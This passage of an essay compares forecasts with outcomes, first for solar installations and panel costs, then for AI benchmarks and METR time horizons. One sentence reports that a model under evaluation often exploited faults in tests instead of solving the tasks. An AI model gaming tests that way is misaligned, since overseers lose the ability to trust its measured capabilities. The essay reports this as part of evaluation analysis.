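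The IEA's reply is that nobody at the agency predicted those flat lines, because its scenarios follow stated policy and aren't forecasts. The agency has called the main one, now the Stated Policies Scenario, "a mirror to the plans of today's policymakers", according to Evans and Nam's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025). It doesn't assume that governments will meet every target, because analysts first judge whether markets, power grids and finance would allow it. The US Energy Information Administration has defended its own low projections by pointing to policies that later became stronger, according to Boston University's *Signs of Hope?*

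The defence is reasonable, but Koomey doubts that the analysts were right about the effects of unchanged policy. He had a colleague plot three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions. Renewing expiring policies instead of letting them lapse nearly doubled yearly solar additions by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. More ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar power.

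He objects first that panels follow Wright's law, with cost falling by 20 to 25% for each doubling of cumulative capacity. Twenty more years at 100 gigawatts a year would have taken the world from 400 to 2,400 gigawatts, or about 2.6 doublings, and roughly halved the cost. Buyers would presumably want more panels each year at half the price. His second objection is that if policy caused the past growth, growth should continue under the same policy rather than stop suddenly. The agency could answer that a government paying for a fixed number of gigawatts each year gets constant additions for as long as solar power needs the subsidy. But as panels got cheaper, that applied to fewer countries.

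The agency has since come close to agreeing with Koomey. In 2025 it brought back its Current Policies Scenario and warned readers not to call it business as usual. For technologies that are already spreading, it wrote, business as usual would mean "continuing the current process of change and, in some cases, accelerating it". IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* likewise attributes the past gap between the scenarios and the actual growth of wind and solar to technological progress that outpaced policy.

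The net-zero scenario is harder to defend by pointing to policy, because it assumes whatever policies its goal requires. In the 2022 edition, solar additions in that scenario peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world added 593 gigawatts in 2024, as Lopez and his colleagues point out, and nearly reached the scenario's 2040 peak in 2025. A net-zero scenario describes only one possible route, and its designers may prefer other technologies. Lopez and his colleagues think the agency's model left out things that would let a grid absorb more solar power, such as household batteries and factories that make fuel from surplus electricity.

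Pielke's *Hits and Misses* uses the same review to compare technologies. In the scenarios that work backwards from a climate goal, nuclear power grows fast, but actual nuclear output since 2010 has been lower than in every one of them. The main scenarios of 2006 to 2008 projected an enormous rise in coal power, a projection the agency had reduced substantially by 2010. The IEA's analysts were evidently willing to project fast growth for coal, so their flat lines for solar power probably came from their assumptions about solar, not from a general habit of drawing straight lines.

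### When the agency did forecast

The IEA's market reports contain forecasts, so they allow a direct test. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, compared the forecasts for 2022 to 2026 in three of these reports. The figures are for all renewables, not just solar.

| Year of report | Forecast additions, 2022–2026 | Change from the year before |
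|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +28% |

The agency attributed the last revision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made fossil fuels expensive and led governments in Europe and elsewhere to back renewables. No forecaster could be blamed for missing that in 2020, but the larger revision, in percentage terms, came before the invasion. Even the forecast of 1,920 gigawatts was too low. According to industry figures, the world added about 1,950 gigawatts of solar power alone between 2022 and the end of 2025, a year before the forecast period ends.

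So the distinction between scenarios and forecasts explains only part of the agency's record, because its analysts still expected too little when they were trying to predict what would happen.

Other specialists' forecasts were more accurate, but most were also too low. In 2021 the IEA expected 145 gigawatts of new solar power that year, while the research firm BloombergNEF expected 160 to 209 and the consultancy IHS Markit 181, according to PV Tech (2021). Estimates of the actual total range from roughly 170 to 180 gigawatts. BloombergNEF's forecasts in the first quarter of each year have been about 10% too low on average since 2011, according to pv magazine. The yearly market grew by about 25% a year over that period, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's additions would have been about 20% too low. BloombergNEF's analysts therefore expected growth, but only about half as much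 as occurred.

### What 18 experts expected panels to cost

Cost forecasts were also too cautious, though the forecasters weren't extrapolating in a straight line. *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (Curtright, Morgan and Keith, 2008) reports an expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. In 2007, 18 solar specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories assessed 26 technologies, from ordinary silicon to designs that existed only in laboratories. For each technology, they gave the probability that modules, the finished panels that builders install, would cost no more than a certain price per watt by 2030 and by 2050.

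Modules then cost about $3.50 a watt when bought in bulk. The researchers first chose a target of $0.30, roughly the price at which solar power could compete with other large low-carbon power stations. The first experts to answer called this "way too low", so the researchers added a second target of $1.20. The table shows the answers for any solar technology, and roughly when world prices reached each target.

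| Price per watt | Experts' answers in 2007 | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | All 18 gave at least a 70% chance by 2030, and most were certain | About 2011 |
| $0.30 | 7 of 18 gave a better-than-even chance by 2030, and 10 of 18 by 2050 | About 2018 |

The answers about $1.20 weren't wrong, since an expert who is sure of a price by 2030 may expect it much sooner. The answers about $0.30 were much too pessimistic. The price fell to that level in 2018, but eight of the 18 experts had given it at most a 50% chance of doing so even by 2050.

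The experts also gave price ranges for 2030 under four policy scenarios. For crystalline silicon, the ordinary kind of panel, the six who answered gave best estimates between $0.60 and $2.00 a watt. The lowest price any of them thought possible, under the most favourable policies, was $0.20. In September 2026 good silicon modules cost €0.114 a watt in Europe, or about 13 US cents, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). American buyers pay about 38 cents (about 25 cents in 2007 money) because of import restrictions.

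The panel would also have been years too late on both prices if it had extrapolated the exponential trend. Module prices had fallen by nearly a factor of ten since the early 1980s, or about 9% a year. At that rate, the price would have fallen from $3.50 to $1.20 in about 2019 and to $0.30 in about 2034. A straight-line forecast would have been far too early, because the price had dropped by about a dollar a year and would have reached zero by 2011.

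The experts had reason to expect slower progress than the long-run trend. Prices had barely fallen for a decade, although installed capacity had grown nearly tenfold. A shortage of purified silicon explained some of this, but Curtright and colleagues thought the flat prices might also mean the industry was maturing and would cut costs more slowly from then on. They expected that only a new class of device would bring prices below a dollar. But ordinary silicon fell below that price within about five years, once the shortage ended and Chinese factories expanded.

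This pessimism led them to conclude that solar power might struggle to compete for bulk electricity in the next 40 years, and to advise governments to be cautious about large subsidies for installing existing panels. However, when the experts were asked what would cut prices most, a majority chose more installation over more research. The yearly market has since grown more than a hundredfold, mostly with improved versions of the panels that already existed.

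A panel of 18 is small, but Meng and colleagues compared expert surveys with cost models and found that experts on other energy technologies also often underestimated how much costs would fall.

### Projections for 2050 that came true by 2023

Recent cost projections have had the same problem. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, covers 40 studies released since 2020, with more than 150 scenarios for solar power, wind power and batteries, and compares their projections with actual costs. At the end of 2023, a large solar power station cost about $500 per kilowatt on average worldwide. The studies' average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630. About half were above the 2023 cost and half below, so a typical study implied almost no progress in 27 years.

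Most of the projected cost curves fell quickly until 2030 and then flattened, so the forecasters assumed that progress would slow. The lowest projected costs for 2050 were about a quarter of the highest. Projected costs for the United States in 2050 were 30% above current costs, but the comparison may be unfair if "current" means the world average, because building solar power costs more in the United States.

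America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has more than halved its projection of what a large solar power station will cost in 2050, from $1,500 per kilowatt in its 2015 edition to $700 in its 2024 edition. Its projected cost of the electricity, including all spending over the station's lifetime, fell from $91 to $21 per megawatt-hour. The comparison of station costs is rough because the older NREL figures measured capacity differently and covered only modules. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a dataset in which the same team extends the study, scales them up by about a third to compensate. NREL has learned from its errors, but its projection for 2050 is still above the average price that builders worldwide paid in 2023.

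### Why the projections were too cautious

The simplest explanation is old data. The cost of building solar power has fallen for 15 years in a row and is down 88% since 2010 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*), or about 13% a year. A modeller who uses a three-year-old figure therefore starts about 50% too high, before making any assumption about the future. In 2015, critics said solar costs had already reached the levels the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040.

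Modellers also build in limits. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models missed the growth of solar power partly because modellers capped how much could be installed and set a minimum cost. Some models also left out learning curves (another name for Wright's law). Koomey recalls that when he and his colleagues studied how the US government's main energy model treated wind, they found three layers of arbitrary limits that kept wind power out even with a high carbon tax. He suspects that the IEA's model had similar limits for solar power, but he had no direct evidence. Modellers can have good reason to include limits, because power grids do struggle with electricity that arrives only when the sun shines, but the limits in the models often took effect long before the real ones did.

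Caps on capacity also make cost projections worse, even if the modeller has the right learning rate. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of capacity, starting from the 400 gigawatts of 2017. With 100 gigawatts added each year, capacity triples by 2025 and cost falls by 30%. With the real growth to about 3,000 gigawatts, cost falls by 48%. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025), a column by members of the team that reviewed the 40 studies, finds that learning rates have been fairly stable but that forecasters assume too few doublings. The higher projected cost then makes solar power look less attractive in the model, which holds down its projected growth further.

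Forecasters have assumed that the cost of solar power will fall by a smaller percentage each year. They did not extend the past decline in a straight line. Costs fell by 88% in 15 years, so a straight line through those years would reach zero in about 2027. In the 2025 *World Energy Outlook*, the costs of solar, wind and batteries fall by a further 10 to 40% by 2035, according to Evans and Nam. If the cost of solar power instead kept falling by 13% a year, it would drop by about three-quarters in ten years. Woodwell Climate (2026), an American research centre, also finds that energy forecasts still typically assume only minor price cuts.

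The case is closer for capacity. The IEA forecast flat additions, a straight line, year after year while real additions kept rising. Such misses should have led a careful forecaster to damp growth less, but the agency's main scenario changed that way only late. In the 2024 edition, solar generation quadruples by 2030 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). The rule that analysts may count only announced policies would produce the same pattern, as long as governments kept announcing stronger ones. But the market forecasts had no such rule and were still too low, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Neither can a habit of drawing straight lines, because BloombergNEF's analysts expected growth and their forecasts were also too low.

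### Is a flat forecast right now?

In 2025 many people in the industry expected solar installations to grow faster. That April, Lopez and his colleagues wrote that the world could be installing 1,000 gigawatts a year by some point between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 a year during the 2030s. BloombergNEF first projected 700 gigawatts for 2025 and then raised its projection. It later counted 655 gigawatts installed that year.

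According to the trade association SolarPower Europe, growth in the yearly solar market slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The market is now shrinking. The table compares three organisations' latest figures for yearly additions, taken from Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026), Joule Post, pv Europe and GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*.

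| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 634 GW | 547 GW | 632 GW |
| BloombergNEF | 655 GW | 556 GW | 658 GW |
| SolarPower Europe, medium scenario | 664 GW | 612 GW | 864 GW |

Even the 2025 figures differ, and the IEA has revised its own. In April 2026 it put 2025 additions at 605 gigawatts, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe's forecasts are also from June, and the other two are from November, when the outlook was worse.

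BloombergNEF, the IEA and SolarPower Europe now all forecast solar growth close to a straight line, with about the same capacity added each year. BloombergNEF and the IEA expect the world to install about as much in 2030 as it did in 2025, with a dip in between, which is very nearly the flat line that Hoekstra mocked. The IEA forecasts 3,600 gigawatts of new capacity over the six years from 2026 to 2031, an average of 600 a year (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). SolarPower Europe, the most optimistic of the three, has lowered its forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7,100 to 6,600 gigawatts (*Global Solar Market Outlook 2026*, 2026). Adding 664 gigawatts every year to the present 3,000 or so would give about 6,300 by 2030, while continuing the 2025 growth rate of about 28% would give about 10,500.

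This time forecasters give specific reasons for expecting a slowdown. Until June 2025 a Chinese solar farm could sell its power at a fixed price for 15 to 20 years, according to the IEA's *Renewable electricity* (2025). The government then made new projects bid for contracts and sell on the open market, where prices collapse at midday in provinces with many solar panels. BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 gigawatts in 2026, down from 383 the year before. It also sees other large markets becoming saturated, with grid operators switching off solar farms more often and governments slowing construction in response. Jenny Chase and her colleagues at the firm wrote that 2026 is when "the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic", after nearly two decades in which most analysts had seriously underestimated solar power.

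In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 649 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2026, almost exactly what it installed in 2025. It has since cut that forecast to 584 and then to 556. A forecast of constant annual installations would have been far too low in most of the previous 20 years, but it now looks about 17% too high for 2026. The slump also supports one part of the IEA's old defence, since a policy change in one country has done much to stop two decades of growth.

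Whether additions stay flat until 2030 depends a good deal on countries outside China. BloombergNEF's figures imply that additions there will rise 15%, from 272 gigawatts in 2025 to 313 in 2026. If that growth rate continued and China stayed at 243, the world would install about 790 gigawatts in 2030, well above the firm's forecast of 658. The firm expects less because it thinks the glut of midday power will spread, and Joule Post reports that the glut has already reached Brazil and much of Europe. When yearly additions last fell, in 2018 by GlobalData's count, some analysts also thought fast growth was ending, but by 2025 additions were more than six times higher.

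## AI milestones: benchmarks, competitions and time horizons

For most of AI's history, specialists had no data series comparable to the decades of installation figures available to solar forecasters, and they judged how far off a milestone was from a general sense of its difficulty. In 1997, shortly after Kasparov lost at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. By 2014, a program by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom could beat a professional who gave it a head start of four stones. Coulom told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

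Hut's guess was about 80 years too late and Coulom's about 8. Hut was a fan of Go, while Coulom was a leading Go programmer. AlphaGo added neural networks and far more computing power to the kind of search Coulom's program used, so a trend fitted to the older programs might also have given too late a date. Famous misses like these can't show how often specialists are wrong.

### Four AI questions from 2022

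Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 forecasting questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some participants were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

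Four of these questions were about AI. MATH is a set of school competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

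| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such miss would prove little. Four misses in the same direction look worse, but they aren't independent, because they all stem from the rapid improvement of language models. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the tournament ended.

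Participants expected too much progress in climate technology. The median specialist forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their errors were smaller for AI and larger for climate technology.

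Straight-line thinking might explain the AI answers, but not the climate ones. Harvey and Reimers found that people extending graphs tend towards a moderate growth rate. That tendency would produce both errors, since AI improved much faster than a typical technology and hydrogen much more slowly. A simpler explanation for hydrogen is that forecasters may have believed the large subsidies governments were promising in 2022 would quickly bring its cost down.

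Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which simple rules predict well. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend rule would have beaten the participants on the AI questions.

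### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, analysed the results with the organisers. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents were younger and more bullish about AI than AI specialists as a whole.

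| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in software | 55% (later 71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
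| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The "later" figures came from o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

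The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's analyst identified two likely causes from the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave. Some respondents said that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. This second group could have foreseen the technical progress and still forecast a low published score.

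On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the best score ended seven points below the median forecast. Respondents had reasonably argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on the benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, although many respondents extrapolated exponentially, often writing that revenue would double or triple each year. Part of the shortfall came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. Combined revenue at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion, and tripling it would have given about $19 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8 times, so even forecasters who tripled the year-end figure would have been more than a third too low.

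Respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. On revenue, only 58% did. Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The organisers ran the survey again in January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion that can be answered at the end of the year.

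### Time horizons

Percentage scores stop at 100, so a test can't measure further improvement once a model scores close to that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no such limit, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. According to its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

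The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in an online discussion, *tdko's Shortform*. Both figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, and the system usually works several times faster.

METR's first study found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR chose not to fit a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and early data can't reveal a ceiling.

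In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, those rates multiply the time horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17. So people who extend an exponential trend in the same data can differ by nearly a factor of five after a year, depending on the start date they choose.

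The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take and for their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

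However, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI systems, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 50% horizon still rose from about an hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling every three to four months, although a forecaster who knew about the easy stretch in early 2025 could reasonably have expected growth to slow after it.

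By then METR was running out of long tasks. As models solved more of the tasks, its results depended more on how it analysed them, and METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In the June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests instead of solving the tasks, and METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how staff treated those attempts.

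### AI 2027, a forecast of accelerating growth

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research, so each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. This is faster than even the simple rule of constant-percentage growth. The writers considered the scenario the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

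A commenter in the same online discussion as tdo estimated from the scenario's published curve that the 80% horizon would be about 4 hours at the end of 2025. The best measured figure in April 2026 was still 1.5 hours. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found the 80% horizon growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve. They also said the curve contained an error, and that progress was at 1.04 times the pace of the curve they had meant to publish. This defence is partly convincing because the intended trajectory came from a model they had published at the time, although readers in 2025 saw the curve with the error.

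Across all the quantitative predictions in AI 2027, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Others considered very fast growth possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly good arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, about three and a half times the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts by several groups over 18 months and found that AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, while most other people were too cautious.

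In November 2026 the comparison with the scenario reversed on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The version of their model they had used less than three months earlier gave such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%, so the size of the acceleration surprised even people who had forecast accelerating progress in 2025.

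### Exponential forecasts that were still too low

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 people in the survey for 2025. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some in case the faster recent trend was real. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) replaced the forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. The original forecast implied a doubling about every five months, so Cotra had assumed exponential growth but underestimated its rate.

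Another forecast from early 2026 assumed a slowdown and, like Moore's in 1975, named the limit in advance. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, noted that horizons were doubling every three and a half months and predicted a return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent gains to scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback on whether it succeeded. Companies had been spending relatively little on this, so they could increase spending quickly for a while, but not for long.

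Few people assumed the fastest trend would continue at its full pace. Even at the AI Futures Project, the median estimate of the time horizon's doubling time had been 5.5 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened it to between 4 and 4.5 months that April, after progress in coding had again been faster than the three expected. They still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence for when AI would automate coding. By August they were more doubtful, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knew what horizon full automation required and that people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would keep speeding up.

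The clearest case for diagnosing whether forecasters assume constant progress is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the round began, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel forecast what the best would be by the end of December, a little over eight months later. The table compares the median forecasts with simple rules that also start from 1.5 hours. The constant-amount rule takes the gain made since GPT-5, whose horizon METR had measured at 25 minutes about eight months earlier, and adds the same gain again.

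| Forecast or rule | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Constant amount | 2.6 hours |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

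The experts' forecast is exponential and implies one doubling in about seven months. It is close to the trend since 2019 and far below the trend since 2024. The doubling times in the table come from the 50% horizon, but METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes comes from the older set of tasks. If the new set raised it as much as it raised the 50% horizon, the constant-amount forecast would be about 2.4 hours, still well below the experts' median.

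Experts who had studied the 80% chart could have chosen the slower trend, a seven-month doubling, without any bias against fast growth. Commenters on the *METR Time Horizons* post noted that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower growth after o3, while the 50% horizon kept growing quickly. Some of them suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

On 8 May METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was about 90% of the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away. Todd, a panel member, had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

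Figures for later models are less direct. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses scores on other benchmarks to estimate that the frontier was at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That would be almost 18-fold growth since 20 April, faster than any of METR's trends, so it could reflect the conversion between benchmarks as much as the models themselves. Even so, the panel's median for December was almost certainly too low, since one new model could pass it by improving on May's figure by only a tenth.

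#### The eight-hour question

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for December. If the horizon grew from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months and then kept adding hours at the same rate, it would reach 8 hours in about September 2028. If it kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach 8 hours by September 2027. The median expert's date was therefore later than even a constant number of added hours per year would imply.

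The medians of two questions needn't be consistent, because a different person can be the median respondent each time, and people often answer more cautiously when they have to name a date. Some experts may also have doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks. But the answers suggest that the experts expected the growth rate to fall steeply after the first year, which is heavy damping. If the trend since 2024 had continued, AI would have reached the 8-hour mark about seven months after the survey opened.

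In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave the AI results that occurred a much lower probability than the specialists did. By April 2026, they expected AI to reach the 8-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's overall effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They seem to have learned from repeatedly underestimating AI progress, as one would expect of forecasters who assumed a trend would slow and then watched it continue.

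### Scores that stop at 100%

The panel's forecast for a programming benchmark looks more like a straight line. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

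A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, and that the leading models had each solved one, or about 7%, when the panel answered. Going from 7% to 14% in a year and then to 33% over four more years means adding 7 points in the first year and about 5 a year after that. On the percentage scale, this is nearly constant progress with a slight slowdown. Each problem is worth almost 7 points, so the forecast amounts to one more problem in 2026 and three more by 2030. GPT-5.2 solved five, but the earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so the frontier as a whole had moved less than the jump in the best score suggests.

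On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd later identified two mistakes in the set of forecasts. The first was a form of damping. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so the forecasts often lay halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The second was a form of straight-line thinking, which treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

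Doubling can't continue above 50%, however, so a percentage score needs another scale. A common choice is the log-odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of problems solved. The ratio inside the brackets compares solved problems with unsolved ones. Near zero, a doubling of the score adds about the same amount each time. Near 100%, halving the share of unsolved problems does. A score that rises in a straight line on this scale follows an S-shaped curve on the percentage scale.

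FrontierMath scores were 2% when the survey for 2025 began, 40.7% at the end of that year and 94% in September 2026. In log-odds, these scores are about −3.9, −0.4 and 2.8. The gain was 3.5 in the first year and 3.1 in the next nine months, so progress was somewhat faster in 2026. Extending the past year's progress from the end of 2025 to September would have given the following results.

| What stays constant | Forecast for September 2026 |
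|---|---|
| Points added each month | 70% |
| Percentage growth | about 390%, which is impossible |
| Gain in log-odds | 91% |
| Actual score | 94% |

The choice of scale matters more here than whether forecasters tend to expect fast or slow progress. Todd's forecasts from August 2025 imply a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds a year between 2026 and 2030, less than a third of the pace in 2025. But the log-odds calculation uses only two past scores, and the first is so close to zero that a small difference in it would change the result. The calculation was also made after the outcome was known. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected the FrontierMath score to exceed 50% by December, partly after running simulations of progress on the benchmark, but it reached only 40.7%. The analyst attributed the error to giving too much weight to the sudden jump that o3 had produced.

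AI systems now get close to the maximum score on hard tests within a year or two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's most difficult tier, which contains research-level problems. A forecast for 2030 on a test like this is mostly a forecast of when scores will reach the maximum, after which the test can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

#### Tasks on which the score is zero

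Extending a trend doesn't help when the current score is zero. Todd reports that in a survey at the end of 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

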